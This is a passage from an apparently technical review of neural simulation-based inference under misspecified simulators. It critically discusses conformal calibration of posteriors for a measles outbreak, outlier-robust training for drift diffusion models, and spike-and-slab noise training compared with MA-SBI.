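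Bhatnagar and colleagues remark that much of the remaining gap between the simulated and observed flow is a constant offset, and that accounting for it might improve the calibration. The synthetic errors added to their training data included shifts of nearly the whole series, but equally in both directions, so the network could not learn which way to correct.

### Drawing a whole posterior

The network in the river study gives a separate interval for each parameter. Byun and colleagues wanted the full posterior, including the dependence between parameters, and used a technique called flow matching. For each training pair of parameters $\theta$ and contaminated series $z$, a program draws random normal noise $\varepsilon$ and a number $t$ between 0 and 1. Apart from a small correction, it then forms the point

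$$x_t=(1-t)\,\varepsilon+t\,\theta ,$$

which lies on the straight line from the noise to the parameters. The network receives $x_t$, $t$ and $z$, and learns to predict the velocity along that line, $\theta-\varepsilon$. Since many lines pass through the same point, squared loss teaches it their average velocity. To sample from the posterior for a new series, the program starts at a random point and follows the predicted velocities in 100 small steps. Byun and colleagues also amplify the influence of the series slightly during sampling, which ties the draws more closely to the data but means that they no longer follow the learned posterior exactly.

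They reused the artificial simulator with 53 time points. The training set combined 5,000 parameter settings with 30 error curves, for 150,000 series. The errors were proportional to the clean curve's variation, with the correlated part at 5% to 25% of the curve's standard deviation. Their correlation length was 5% to 20% of the series, well below the earlier advice to go up to 60% or 70%.

As Byun and colleagues describe the procedure, every setting receives the same 30 curves, differing only in scale. The 150,000 series then contain only 30 different error shapes, which span at most 30 of the 53 dimensions, so the training errors are always zero in the other 23 or more. Drawing a new curve for every series would remove this gap with almost no extra computation.

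### Conformal risk control

A posterior from a network may be too wide or too narrow. Byun and colleagues correct for this with conformal risk control, a general method for adjusting a set of predictions until its average loss stays below a chosen limit, which *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced. Their loss is the miscoverage, the share of time points at which the observed series lies outside the prediction band. The procedure has four steps:

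1. The program draws 100 parameter settings from the network's posterior for the real series, runs the simulator at each, and adds new synthetic errors.
2. For each of these 100 synthetic series, the network draws 100 parameter settings, and the simulator turns them into curves.
3. A threshold $\lambda$ decides how many of the curves to keep. The more the program keeps, the wider the band and the lower the miscoverage.
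4. The program finds the smallest $\lambda$ that meets the target on the synthetic series and applies it to the real one.

One variant keeps the draws whose starting noise was closest to zero, and the other keeps those to which the network assigns the highest posterior density. With $n$ synthetic series, average miscoverage $\hat R(\lambda)$ and target $\alpha$, the condition in the last step is

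$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

For 100 series and a target of 10%, the average miscoverage on the synthetic series must not exceed 9.1%.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that shuffling all 101 series would not change their joint distribution. Suppose someone who knew all 101 losses picked the smallest $\lambda$ that kept their average at or below 10%. If the real series were equally likely to be any of the 101, its expected loss would also be at most 10%. The rule replaces the real series' loss with the worst possible value, 1, which can only widen the band. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the expected loss is an average over both the calibration sample and the new case. The guarantee therefore does not bound the loss for a particular outbreak or week. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) lists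 the dependence on exchangeability as a limitation, because real data may violate it.

In this application, exchangeability requires the real discrepancy to behave like a draw from the chosen family of Gaussian processes. Byun and colleagues say that nobody can verify this from a single observed series. Even a correct family would not be enough, because the program generates the synthetic series around the real one. In the earlier scalar example, where $\theta$ and the noise both have variance 1, a synthetic observation made this way has a correlation of 0.5 with the real one, but two synthetic observations have a correlation of only 0.25 with each other. Shuffling the real and synthetic observations would therefore change their joint distribution. Byun and colleagues acknowledge that matching the error family does not establish exchangeability, and they call exchangeability a working assumption.

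Conformal methods usually guarantee coverage of a value that the user has yet to see. Here, the band has to cover the same series from which the network has just estimated the parameters, so the user can count the missed points. The guarantee limits how badly the band fits data already in hand and does not extend to future weeks.

The step also takes a lot of computation. Byun and colleagues use another 600 synthetic series to tune the bands, and each of the 700 series needs 100 simulator runs, so every real data set requires about 70,000 runs. That is feasible for a fast epidemic model but would not be for WRF-Hydro, for which Bhatnagar and colleagues had only 400 runs.

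### Narrow bands and wide bands

Byun and colleagues tested the method on 200 artificial series with a target miscoverage of 10%, and then on the measles outbreak in Malawi. The table gives the average width of the bands, in simulator units for the artificial series and in weekly cases for measles. For the artificial data, the bands without the conformal step are for a single series and keep a fixed 90% of the network's draws.

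| Method | Artificial series: points missed | Width | Measles: weeks missed, of 29 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, starting noise | 12.2% | 0.036 | 4 | 2,540 |
| Conformal, posterior density | 7.2% | 0.043 | 4 | 3,157 |
| Standard Bayesian | 0% | 0.207 | 1 | 3,527 |
| No conformal step, starting noise | 0% | 0.060 | 0 | 6,579 |
| No conformal step, posterior density | 0% | 0.060 | 0 | 6,079 |

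On the artificial series, the standard Bayesian bands were about five times as wide as the conformal ones and never missed a point. One conformal variant missed 12.2% of the points on average, which does not contradict the guarantee, because all 200 tests used a single calibration sample. Its miss rate varied a good deal between tests and was about 20% or more in a quarter of them.

The comparison is less favourable to the new method than it looks, because the Bayesian analysis used very poor assumptions about the errors. According to the supplement, its prior for the variance of the independent noise peaks at a value equivalent to noise of 58% of the curve's standard deviation. The true noise never exceeded 2.5%. The prior probability of a variance as small as the true one is about 1 in $10^{692}$, which is too low for 53 observations to overcome. In a simplified version with independent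 noise only, a perfect fit at all 53 points would still leave the most probable noise level at 18%. An analysis that infers this much noise will produce wide bands. In the 2022 study, by contrast, the priors peaked at the assumed true values, and the Bayesian intervals were too narrow. Neither result is strong evidence of how a well-specified Bayesian analysis would perform.

The conformal step accounted for only part of the narrowing. Byun and colleagues report every version for only one artificial series. On that series, the Bayesian band was 0.206 wide, the network's band without the conformal step was 0.060 wide, and the conformal bands were 0.034 wide.

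The study is a weak test of robustness to unknown errors. Its artificial test errors came from the same family of Gaussian processes as the training errors, with the same limits on size and correlation length. They differed only in a scaling factor that shrinks the errors where the clean curve is low, and the conformal step used that factor too. Byun and colleagues chose this design to see how the method performs when its assumptions hold. All 200 tests also used the same true parameter setting, whereas the earlier study used 50 settings.

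Byun and colleagues report how closely the bands follow the contaminated series, but not how far the estimates lie from the true parameters, which they knew. The fit of the bands does not show how well the network recovered those parameters. If the parameters were known exactly, the band would shrink to a single curve and miss nearly every observation, because the observations contain errors and the simulated curves do not. To cover 90% of the observations, the band has to include curves from enough wrong parameter settings to span those errors. Its width therefore does not measure uncertainty about the parameters.

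### The measles outbreak in Malawi

In the measles data, the network's bands were narrower than the Bayesian ones only with the conformal step. Each conformal variant missed four of the 29 weeks with at least 300 reported cases, a miss rate of 13.8% against a target of 10%.

The simulator follows people in 21 age groups as they pass from susceptible to exposed, infectious and recovered. Byun and colleagues took its equations from *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information*. It treats Malawi as one population and has six unknown parameters, including the transmission rate and the number of susceptible people at the start. Its curves have a single, nearly symmetric peak for all values of these parameters. The real epidemic declined asymmetrically, and the missed weeks cluster around its peak and in its late tail.

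*Lessons and Challenges for Measles Control from Unexpected Large Outbreak, Malawi* (Minetti, Kagoli and colleagues, 2013) describes several things that the simulator leaves out. Cases peaked in week 23 in the Southern Region and week 32 in the Central Region, so the national curve combines epidemics with different timing. Health workers vaccinated more than 3.3 million children in weeks 18 to 26, and the government ran further campaigns before and after. A programme that had improved case recording ended in week 35, which may have lowered the later counts.

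Vaccination probably explains only part of the decline. *Measles Outbreak Response Immunization Is Context-Specific* concludes that the campaigns came too late to control the epidemic and did not include the older people who kept it going. Local differences were also large. Kundrick, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Sub-national variation in measles vaccine coverage and outbreak risk*, estimated that the share of people vaccinated ranged from 61% to 99% across districts. The average number of new infections per case in the early phase ranged from 1.00 to 2.56 across areas served by different health facilities.

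The synthetic errors do not represent these structural faults, which have a definite form. A smooth random curve may happen to resemble a late second epidemic or a drop in reporting, but the training data give the network no information that one is likely at that point. The scaling factor in the conformal step worsens the problem in the tail because it follows the square root of the simulated curve's height relative to its peak. Where the curve has fallen to a quarter of its peak, the step assumes errors half as large as at the peak.

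The four missed weeks are weak evidence that the simulator is inadequate, though Byun and colleagues present them as a useful diagnostic of where it fails. With a target miss rate of 10%, about three of the 29 weeks would fall outside the band even if every assumption held, and correlated errors would tend to put them next to each other. The case for a structural fault depends on what epidemiologists know about the outbreak, and the missed weeks are only consistent with it. Byun and colleagues propose a more direct check, comparing summary statistics of the real series with those of the synthetic ones. They also suggest using errors whose behaviour changes over time, or learning the error family from data. Newer methods that separate the discrepancy from the parameters still require a choice about how to describe the discrepancy, and *APIC* (2026) lists an appropriate description among its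 requirements.

Even a good fit would not have shown that the simulator was right. It has no parameter for the share of cases that go unreported. If health workers had recorded only half of all cases throughout the year, the simulator could match the halved curve almost exactly with half as many susceptible people and twice the transmission rate. The band would cover the reported cases just as well, but both estimates would be wrong by a factor of two.

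## Simulation studies: training with outliers

The smooth discrepancies in the river and measles studies shift a whole series by a moderate amount. Other errors ruin only a few observations. In a reaction-time experiment, for example, a participant may press a key before seeing the picture, or look away for several seconds. Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024, revised 2025) measured how much such outliers distort the estimates of networks for amortised inference, and whether putting outliers into the training data helps. Unlike the calibration studies, theirs compared training on contaminated data with training on clean data.

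### The drift diffusion model

Their main test case is a standard psychological model of quick choices between two options. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions*, describe a process in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two boundaries, each of which stands for one response. The model has four main parameters:

- The drift rate $v$ is the average speed at which evidence accumulates. It is high for easy decisions and near zero for very hard ones.
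- The boundary separation $a$ is the distance between the boundaries. A cautious person has a larger $a$.
- The starting point $z$ lies between the boundaries and can favour one response.
- The non-decision time $T_{er}$ is the time needed to take in the stimulus and press the key.

Suppose the noise has unit strength, the process starts midway, and the drift rate is 2. With boundaries 1 apart, 88% of responses are correct and a decision takes 0.19 seconds on average. With boundaries 2 apart, accuracy rises to 98% and the average decision takes 0.48 seconds. The total response time also includes the non-decision time, perhaps 0.3 seconds.

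Wu and colleagues trained a network to turn a list of reaction times and choices into a posterior for these parameters. The simulated experiments had two conditions with different drift rates. Trials are independent in this model, so the network's output does not depend on their order.

### Two measures from robust statistics

The sensitivity curve shows how far one bad observation moves an estimate. The program replaces one observation in a simulated data set with a chosen value $x^c$ and records the change:

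$$\hat\theta(x^c,x_2,\dots,x_n)-\hat\theta(x_1,x_2,\dots,x_n).$$

Wu and colleagues averaged this change over 500 data sets for each of many values of $x^c$. The resulting curve is a finite-sample version of the influence function, which *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) describes as the effect of an infinitesimal contamination at one point.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad observations that can ruin an estimate. For the average it is $1/n$, because one extreme enough value can move the average anywhere. For the median it is about one half. No estimator of a distribution's centre that shifts along with the data can do better, since a majority of bad points can look exactly like a good sample from somewhere else. Simulations need a threshold for "ruined", so Wu and colleagues look for the share of bad observations at which the average estimate is no longer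 within an acceptable distance of the correct one.

Both measures would miss a network that always returned the prior mean, whatever the data. Its sensitivity curve would be flat, and its average error over parameters drawn from the prior would be zero. To rule this out when testing their robust estimators of a mean, Wu and colleagues set the true mean to 3, well away from the prior mean of 0.

### One bad observation is enough

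Wu and colleagues began with a problem that has an exact answer. The data are 10 to 100 draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean $\mu$, which has a standard normal prior. The posterior mean is the sum of the observations divided by $n+1$, so replacing one observation with $x^c$ shifts the posterior mean by $x^c/(n+1)$ on average. In a sample of 20, a single value of 100 shifts it by about 4.8, nearly five times the prior's standard deviation.

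A network trained on clean samples followed this straight line closely for outliers from −100 to 100. The training data almost never included values more than 5 from zero, so the loss did not determine the network's output at 100, and the network continued the line. The sensitivity in this example therefore comes from the clean model as much as from the network, and an exact calculation would be just as sensitive to outliers.

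The same is partly true of the decision model. No response can be faster than the non-decision time, so within the model, a single response at 0.01 seconds means that $T_{er}$ is below 0.01. If the true value is 0.3, nearly 0.3 seconds of non-decision time in every other trial must then be treated as decision time. In the simulations, one very short reaction time among 100 trials lowered the estimates of non-decision time and drift rates and raised the estimate of boundary separation. Long outliers had less effect on the estimated non-decision time but lowered the estimated drift rate in the condition where they occurred.

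As Wu and colleagues changed more trials in one condition to 20-second responses, the estimated drift rate for that condition fell towards zero and the estimated boundary separation rose towards the upper limit of its prior. Several very short responses produced negative estimates of non-decision time. The prior allows only positive values, so an exact posterior would too, which means the network introduced an additional error. Wu and colleagues put the breakdown point at $1/n$, the lowest possible value.

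The researchers also examined how the network converts the posterior into a standard normal distribution and back. For clean data, the true parameters followed a standard normal distribution after conversion. When the researchers changed one reaction time in each data set to 0.01 seconds, the converted parameters no longer followed that distribution. This check requires the true parameters, so it works only in simulations.

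*Amortized and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) later proved a similar result for a related method, in which the network learns the likelihood instead of the posterior. Under mild conditions, even an infinitesimal share of contamination can distort the resulting posterior without limit.

### Training on heavy-tailed outliers

The remedy changes only the simulator. During training, each observation has a 10% chance of coming from a different distribution. For the mean, the program draws

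$$x_i\sim\begin{cases}\mathcal N(\mu,1)&\text{with probability }0.9,\\ t_\nu(\mu,1)&\text{with probability }0.1.\end{cases}$$

The target is still the true $\mu$. Earlier methods added an error to observations. The program instead replaces them, which is equivalent to adding an error that depends on the clean value. The Student-t distribution $t_\nu$ has heavier tails when its degrees of freedom $\nu$ are smaller, and $t_1$ is the Cauchy distribution. Wu and colleagues trained separate networks with $\nu$ equal to 1, 3 and 5.

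All three still recovered the mean well from clean data. The network trained with Cauchy outliers responded almost normally to values near the centre and ignored extreme ones over the whole tested range. Its sensitivity curve resembled that of Tukey's biweight, a classical robust estimator from the 1970s, whose influence is proportional to

$$x\left(1-\frac{x^2}{k^2}\right)^2\ \text{for } |x|\le k,\qquad 0\ \text{for } |x|>k .$$

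Here $x$ is the distance from the centre, and Wu and colleagues set the cut-off $k$ to 6. Their printed formula omits the leading $x$, without which a point at the centre would have the most influence. The network learned from examples a rule similar to the biweight, which a statistician designed by hand.

The resemblance is close but not exact, because the best estimate under the training mixture has no cut-off beyond which points are ignored. In a large sample, a point at distance 2 has a pull of 1.9 under the mixture and 1.6 under the biweight, compared with 2 for an ordinary average. At distance 4, the pulls are 0.7 under the mixture and 1.2 under the biweight. At distance 10, they are 0.2 and 0.

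The networks trained with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom also discounted moderate outliers, but very extreme values regained some influence. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of such values in training, and a rough estimate supports their explanation. If every training batch was new and sample sizes were spread evenly between 10 and 100, the Cauchy network would have received about 45,000 observations more than 100 away from the true mean. The network with 3 degrees of freedom would have received about 23, among some 100 million observations, and the one with 5 would have had about a 3% chance of receiving any.

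In theory, a network should ignore a value of 100 under all three distributions. But even when a distribution $q$ allows an error, training may not include an example of it. Wu and colleagues tried to compensate by training the networks with 3 and 5 degrees of freedom for 1.5 and 2 times as long, respectively, which was far too short for values this rare.

The breakdown test replaced a growing share of the observations with −100 while the true mean stayed at 3. The Cauchy network tolerated the largest share, followed by the networks with 3 and 5 degrees of freedom. When every observation was −100, the estimate returned to 0, the prior mean. An estimator that shifts with the data would have moved to −100, and such estimators have a breakdown point of at most one half. That limit doesn't apply to the network, because its prior makes a mean of −100 practically impossible.

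### Which reaction times the network can discount

For the decision model, each training trial had a 10% chance of becoming a random guess. A coin flip determined the choice, and a new reaction time was drawn from one of four distributions, which placed outliers at very different reaction times. Three were folded Student-t distributions (the absolute value of a Student-t draw), and the fourth was uniform between 0 and 20 seconds.

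| Training outliers | Shorter than 0.1 s | Longer than 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| Folded t, 1 degree of freedom | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Folded t, 3 degrees of freedom | 7.3% | 0.21% |
| Folded t, 5 degrees of freedom | 7.6% | 0.017% |
| Uniform, 0–20 s | 0.5% | 50% |

All four networks trained with outliers resisted single outliers much better than the one trained on clean data, and the remaining differences among them matched the pattern in the table. The network trained on uniform outliers had the largest errors in drift rate and boundary separation when an outlier was very short, and it broke down at the lowest share of 0.01-second responses. For 20-second responses the order was reversed. The uniform network tolerated the highest share before breaking down, followed by the networks trained on folded t outliers with 1, 3 and 5 degrees of freedom.

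The folded Cauchy version withstood contamination of about 25%. Only one of the two conditions contained bad trials, so this is roughly 12 of the 100 trials. With a 10% chance of contamination per trial, a 50-trial condition reaches 25% in only about one in 1,000 training sets. The network therefore tolerated far more outliers than its training data usually contained, perhaps because it can detect that a 0.01-second response is impossible whether there are five of them or twelve.

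The uniform version was also robust to reaction times of 20 to 25 seconds, longer than any outlier in its training data. The exact posterior under its training assumptions would not have been, because if outliers never exceed 20 seconds, a 22-second response must be a genuine decision, and a very informative one. The network instead treated it like the 19-second outliers in its training data. This extrapolation is useful, but the training loss does not guarantee it, and the clean-trained network's extrapolation had the opposite effect.

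Wu and colleagues recommend the Cauchy distribution because they consider 20-second reaction times exceptionally rare in real experiments and the limits of the uniform distribution arbitrary. This is a judgement about the actual errors, $p$. In a task where people often leave the screen for a while but never press a key early, the uniform distribution could be better.

The test outliers are copies of a single value in one condition, whereas training spreads random values over both conditions. This makes the study a stronger check of how the networks handle unexpected errors than tests that draw from the training distribution. But every test outlier is still an isolated bad trial with a guessed response, the kind of error the networks were trained on.

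### The cost on clean data

Wu and colleagues then measured how much efficiency the robust network loses when the data contain no outliers. For the mean, they used 20,000 clean samples of 20 observations each and defined the loss by the ratio of the clean-trained network's posterior variance to the robust network's. The loss was 9.0% with 1 degree of freedom (the Cauchy version), 5.5% with 3 and 3.3% with 5. The Cauchy version's posterior is about as wide as if the user had discarded two of the 20 observations.

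The average error of the estimates grew by only 0.1% to 0.2%, however. Most of the cost is therefore in the stated uncertainty.

This also complicates the comparison with classical methods. In samples of the same size, the efficiency loss is 4.8% for Hampel's estimator, 17.0% for Huber's and 11.2% for Tukey's biweight. In robust statistics, efficiency loss refers to how much more the estimates actually scatter, while the network's 9.0% refers to its reported width.

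The losses were much larger for the decision model. The next table gives their range over the model's five parameters, from 10,000 clean data sets of 100 trials each. The last column shows how many of the training outliers fall below 2 seconds, where many genuine decision times also lie.

| Training outliers | Loss in accuracy | Loss in efficiency | Outliers below 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folded t, 1 degree of freedom | 12–24% | 27–43% | 70% |
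| Folded t, 3 degrees of freedom | 14–28% | 31–43% | 86% |
| Folded t, 5 degrees of freedom | 14–27% | 29–43% | 90% |
| Uniform, 0–20 s | 6–15% | 24–36% | 10% |

These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is because they are relative to the robust network's larger error and variance. A 24% loss in accuracy means the robust network's average error is 32% larger than the clean-trained network's. The 43% loss in efficiency for the non-decision time means its posterior variance is 75% larger. Robust training makes the estimates themselves noticeably worse here, whereas in estimating a mean it mainly increased the stated uncertainty.

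For the mean, heavier tails brought more robustness but a greater loss of efficiency. Wu and colleagues found no systematic relationship here. The versions with 3 and 5 degrees of freedom lose at least as much efficiency as the Cauchy version and are less robust to long outliers. This is probably because the simulated outliers overlap with genuine reaction times to different degrees. A guess after 12 seconds is usually easy to recognize, but one after 0.6 seconds looks like any other response. A network trained on many such short guesses therefore has to give every ordinary trial less weight. The uniform distribution overlaps least with genuine reaction times and loses the least efficiency.

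Users can reduce the drawback by assuming fewer than 10% outliers in training, but Wu and colleagues found in further simulations that this also lowered the breakdown point.

### A reanalysis of real decisions

Finally, Wu and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Ratcliff and Rouder. Over many sessions, three students judged whether squares of black, white and grey pixels were bright or dark. They had to be fast in some blocks and accurate in others. In the speed blocks, a "too slow" message followed every response that took longer than 0.55 seconds. Each student contributed about 4,000 usable trials under each instruction.

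The original analysis discarded responses that took less than 0.2 or more than 2.5 seconds, a rule documented with the data in the R package rtdists. Wu and colleagues gave both the full and the cleaned data to two networks, one trained on clean simulations and one trained with folded Cauchy outliers. If a network discounts outliers, removing them beforehand should make little difference.

The robust network's estimates changed little, but the clean-trained network's estimates changed considerably under the speed instruction, especially for two of the students. Most of the outliers under that instruction were short, with 95% of them between 0.123 and 0.199 seconds. Under the accuracy instruction, most were between 2.5 and 7 seconds and mattered less. Some of these may not have been errors, since a person told to be accurate may hesitate.

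There are no true parameters to compare with, but some differences between the conditions are well established. People set their boundaries closer together when they have to be fast. Two conventional analyses of the cleaned data agree on this, the original and a maximum-likelihood fit by Singmann (2026) in *Reanalysis of Ratcliff and Rouder (1998) with Diffusion Model and LBA*. The table shows the boundary separations from both analyses on a common scale.

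| Student | Original: speed | Original: accuracy | Singmann: speed | Singmann: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.F. | 0.80 | 1.48 | 0.88 | 1.98 |
| K.R. | 0.73 | 1.86 | 0.82 | 2.20 |
| N.H. | 0.79 | 1.60 | 1.13 | 1.84 |

The robust network's estimates showed the expected difference in the full data, while the clean-trained network's did not. The robust network also estimated the drift rates in the right order, from the darkest squares to the brightest. For two students, the clean-trained network severely underestimated the non-decision time under the speed instruction and overestimated the boundary separation, as in the simulations. It also overestimated the drift rates, although short outliers had lowered them in the simulations, so the simulated sensitivity curves predicted only part of the effect of real outliers.

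Removing outliers by a fixed rule can also affect the estimates. In Singmann's fit, the rule removed every response faster than 0.2 seconds. A person's estimated non-decision time cannot exceed their fastest remaining response, because the likelihood would then be zero. Under the speed instruction, the estimates for three people were 0.195, 0.196 and 0.196 seconds, so the cut-off probably determined them. The original analysis, which fitted summaries of the reaction-time distributions, put the non-decision times between 0.228 and 0.274 seconds. A network trained with outliers needs no sharp cut-off, but its estimates depend instead on the assumed outlier distribution.

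The agreement between full and cleaned data shows that the robust network is stable, but not that its estimates are correct. Ratcliff and Rouder found that the drift rate and starting point have to vary from trial to trial to explain why errors are sometimes faster and sometimes slower than correct responses. The simulator behind both networks keeps them fixed within a condition, and replacing 10% of the trials with guesses does not add the missing variation to the ordinary trials.

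### Choosing the outliers, and data with more structure

Users of the method must choose the outlier distribution and the share of outliers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this requires a general idea of the range of likely errors. They suggest inferring the share as an extra parameter, as with an unknown noise strength, but expect this to be difficult when outliers are few or differ in form from those in training. The R package bmm already estimates the share in ordinary likelihood-based fitting, using a mixture of genuine reaction times and uniformly distributed outliers.

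Changing any assumption also requires training a new network, which took 158 minutes for the reanalysis. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) avoids this by leaving the trained network unchanged and adjusting the data summary it receives.

Wu and colleagues caution that correlated data with many dimensions may be harder to handle. Reaction times suit the method unusually well because each trial consists of two numbers, the trials are independent, and hundreds of good ones show what a normal response looks like. In a time series, whether a value is suspicious depends on its neighbours, and a single fault can affect a long run of values. Errors can also be harmful without being extreme. In the example of late weekend reporting, no daily count is more than 10% from the truth, so the data contain none of the isolated extreme values that the network has learned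 to discount.

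## Simulation studies: fixed noise against methods that learn the error

Researchers who study reaction times know roughly what a bad trial looks like, but for many simulators, nobody knows which part of the output is wrong or by how much. Without that knowledge, researchers can train with a single broad noise distribution and hope it covers the real error, or they can learn the error from extra information, such as a large set of real observations or some cases with known parameters. Several studies since 2022 have compared these approaches on simulated problems with known answers.

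### How networks trained on clean data fail

In *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference*, Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022) tested three kinds of network trained on clean simulations. In their simplest test, the simulator draws 100 values from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and the network receives only the sample mean and standard deviation. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the test data raised the sample standard deviation to about 2.2, roughly 17 standard errors above the simulator's usual value of 1.

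An exact analysis of the assumed model would have given almost the same estimate as before, because in this model the sample standard deviation carries no information about the mean. The networks' posteriors were far from the exact one. A network that learns the posterior and one that learns the likelihood gave ranges for the mean that did not overlap. The error varied unpredictably from one training run to the next, so no fixed correction could remove it.

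This failure to extrapolate adds to the error that a wrong simulator causes in any analysis. With enough data, standard sampling methods still converge on the parameters that bring the model's distribution closest to the real one. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) describes this estimate as wrong but interpretable. A network's estimate has no such guarantee when the input lies outside the training data.

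Cannon and colleagues tried two remedies that leave the training data clean. One averages several networks trained from different random starts, and the other steers training towards solutions that change little when the weights change. Both helped in some tests but not others. Approximate Bayesian computation performed well on two of the three models, perhaps because its tolerance acts as an assumed error.

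### Spike-and-slab noise

In the same year, Ward and colleagues tested a form of contaminated training that they called noisy neural posterior estimation, or NNPE. The network receives summary statistics of the simulated data, each rescaled to have variance 1. During training, a program adds an independent error to each statistic:

$$\varepsilon_j\sim\begin{cases}\mathcal N(0,\,0.01^2)&\text{with probability }0.5,\\ \text{Cauchy}(0,\,0.25)&\text{with probability }0.5.\end{cases}$$

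The narrow part is the "spike" and the wide part is the "slab". Half of the slab errors are smaller than 0.25, but about 3% are larger than 5. The mixture encodes the assumption that the simulator gets some statistics almost exactly right and may get others very wrong.

In the test with late weekend reporting, the network received six summaries of a year-long epidemic instead of the daily counts. These included the epidemic's average size, the day of its peak and the correlation between successive days. Late reporting clearly distorts only the correlation, so an error that recurs every week in the raw data becomes a large error in one of the six inputs, which is the kind of error the slab represents.

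Ward and colleagues compared NNPE with clean training and with their own denoising method, using 1,000 test cases per problem. The table shows mean squared errors for three of their four problems, scaled so that always guessing the prior mean would score about 1.

| Problem and parameter | Clean training | NNPE | Denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, average of 10 means | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
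| Epidemic, infection rate | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Epidemic, recovery rate | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Tumours, number of cells | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Tumours, number of tumour centres | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Tumours, cancer cells per centre | 1.92 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

For the infection rate, training on clean data gave worse results than ignoring the data, while NNPE removed more than 80% of the error. The Gaussian problem is the earlier scalar example at a different scale, with a theoretical error of 0.750 for training on clean data and 0.667 for training with the correct noise. Spike-and-slab noise is the wrong distribution here because the real errors are normal and affect every input, but training with it still achieved about 60% of the possible improvement.

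The tumour problem shows the method's limits. In its test data, most tumours have no cancer cells in their cores, as if the tissue there had died. By the stated settings, this removes nearly half of all cancer cells, so fewer cells seem to have turned cancerous around each centre. Even with noise in training, the estimates of how many cells had done so were worse than the prior mean.

The denoising method uses the same spike-and-slab distribution as NNPE but trains the network on clean data. For each real observation, it samples clean statistics that could have produced the observation under the assumed errors, runs the network on each, and pools the posteriors. With perfect networks and unlimited sampling, the two methods would give the same answer. The denoising method's slight lead in the table therefore comes from easier computation rather than a better assumption about the error. The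 method also lets the user change the assumed errors without retraining, but it needs a separate sampling run for every observation.

When the simulator was correct, denoising gave slightly wider posteriors than necessary, and clean training was marginally more accurate.

### NNPE on five benchmark problems

Arunkumar and colleagues used NNPE as a rival to their own method, MA-SBI, in June 2026. They measured each method by how much of the gap it closed between a clean-trained network and an ideal one that receives the data with the error removed:

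$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{E_{\text{clean}}-E_{\text{method}}}{E_{\text{clean}}-E_{\text{ideal}}}.$$

$E$ is the mean squared error of the estimates for the epidemic and drift diffusion problems. For the other three, it is the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell the network's posterior samples from those of a reference posterior. An accuracy of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell them apart.

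| Problem | Clean training | NNPE | Ideal | Gap closed by NNPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic with reporting delays | 40.41 | 1.066 | 0.002 | 97% |
| Drift diffusion model | 0.0455 | 0.0218 | 0.0217 | 99% |
| SLCP (five parameters, complex posterior) | 0.784 | 0.768 | 0.742 | 20% |
| Two Moons (posterior with two crescents) | 0.924 | 0.967 | 0.716 | −21% |
| Gaussian, five dimensions | 0.557 | 0.558 | 0.504 | −2% |

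The 20% for SLCP does not match the scores beside it, which give 38%.

Arunkumar and colleagues attribute the two successes to errors that were small and close to the kind used in training. That description fits the drift diffusion model, where the errors shifted reaction times according to the instructions people received. It fits the epidemic less well, because the errors there moved whole blocks of reported cases to other days, and estimates from training on clean data were typically wrong by a factor of about 90 or more. The 97% also overstates the success. The squared error is on a logarithmic scale, so the remaining 1.066 means that estimates were typically wrong by a factor of two to three, compared with 3–5% for the ideal network.

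In the Gaussian problem, the result depended heavily on the strength of the noise. The real error had a length of 0.30. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each of the five dimensions has a length of 0.67, and training with it gave −88%. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.134, which matches the length of the real error, raised the result to −2%.

Neither figure shows that the noise-trained network gave bad answers, because the reference posterior is the one for the data without the error. A network that correctly allows for an unknown error must return a wider posterior, as in the scalar example, and this score penalizes the extra width. The noise Arunkumar and colleagues describe for the Gaussian problem is also isotropic with a single standard deviation, not a spike-and-slab mixture.

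### Can noise help without side information?

MA-SBI uses a text description of the conditions of each observation, such as the instructions given to participants or a public-health bulletin. A small network estimates the error from this text, and the program subtracts the estimate from the data before passing them to the network trained on clean data. Arunkumar and colleagues proved that the amount of information the text contains about the error limits how much any such subtraction can help. They conclude that training with noise, which uses no text, should close none of the gap.

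The theorem does not support this conclusion, because it covers only corrections subtracted from the input of a fixed network. Training with noise changes the network itself. The theorem's own Gaussian model shows the difference. The parameter has variance 0.25, the measurement noise 0.09 and the error 0.16 in each dimension. A clean-trained network multiplies its input by 0.735 and has a mean squared error of 0.153. A network trained with the correct noise multiplies by 0.5 and has an error of 0.125. With the error removed, the best possible result is 0.066, so noise alone closes

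$$\frac{0.153-0.125}{0.153-0.066}\approx32\%$$

of the gap.

The experiments contradict the claim too. Without using any text, NNPE closed 97% and 99% of the gap on two problems. Its squared error on the epidemic was lower than MA-SBI's, 1.07 against 4.55, and on the drift diffusion model the two were almost equal. When Arunkumar and colleagues replaced the informative text with filler, MA-SBI still closed 67% of the gap on the epidemic and 27% on the drift diffusion model. A constant correction can close part of the gap if the errors do not average to zero, but the theorem assumes they do.

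MA-SBI was far better than NNPE on the other three problems, closing 91–95% of the gap. But these results depend on unusually good training data. Arunkumar and colleagues trained the small network on pairs of faulty and clean outputs generated from the same inputs, so the error could be calculated directly. With real data, running the simulator on the same inputs would require knowing the parameters that the user wants to estimate. For that case, they propose matching the distributions of real and simulated data within each condition.

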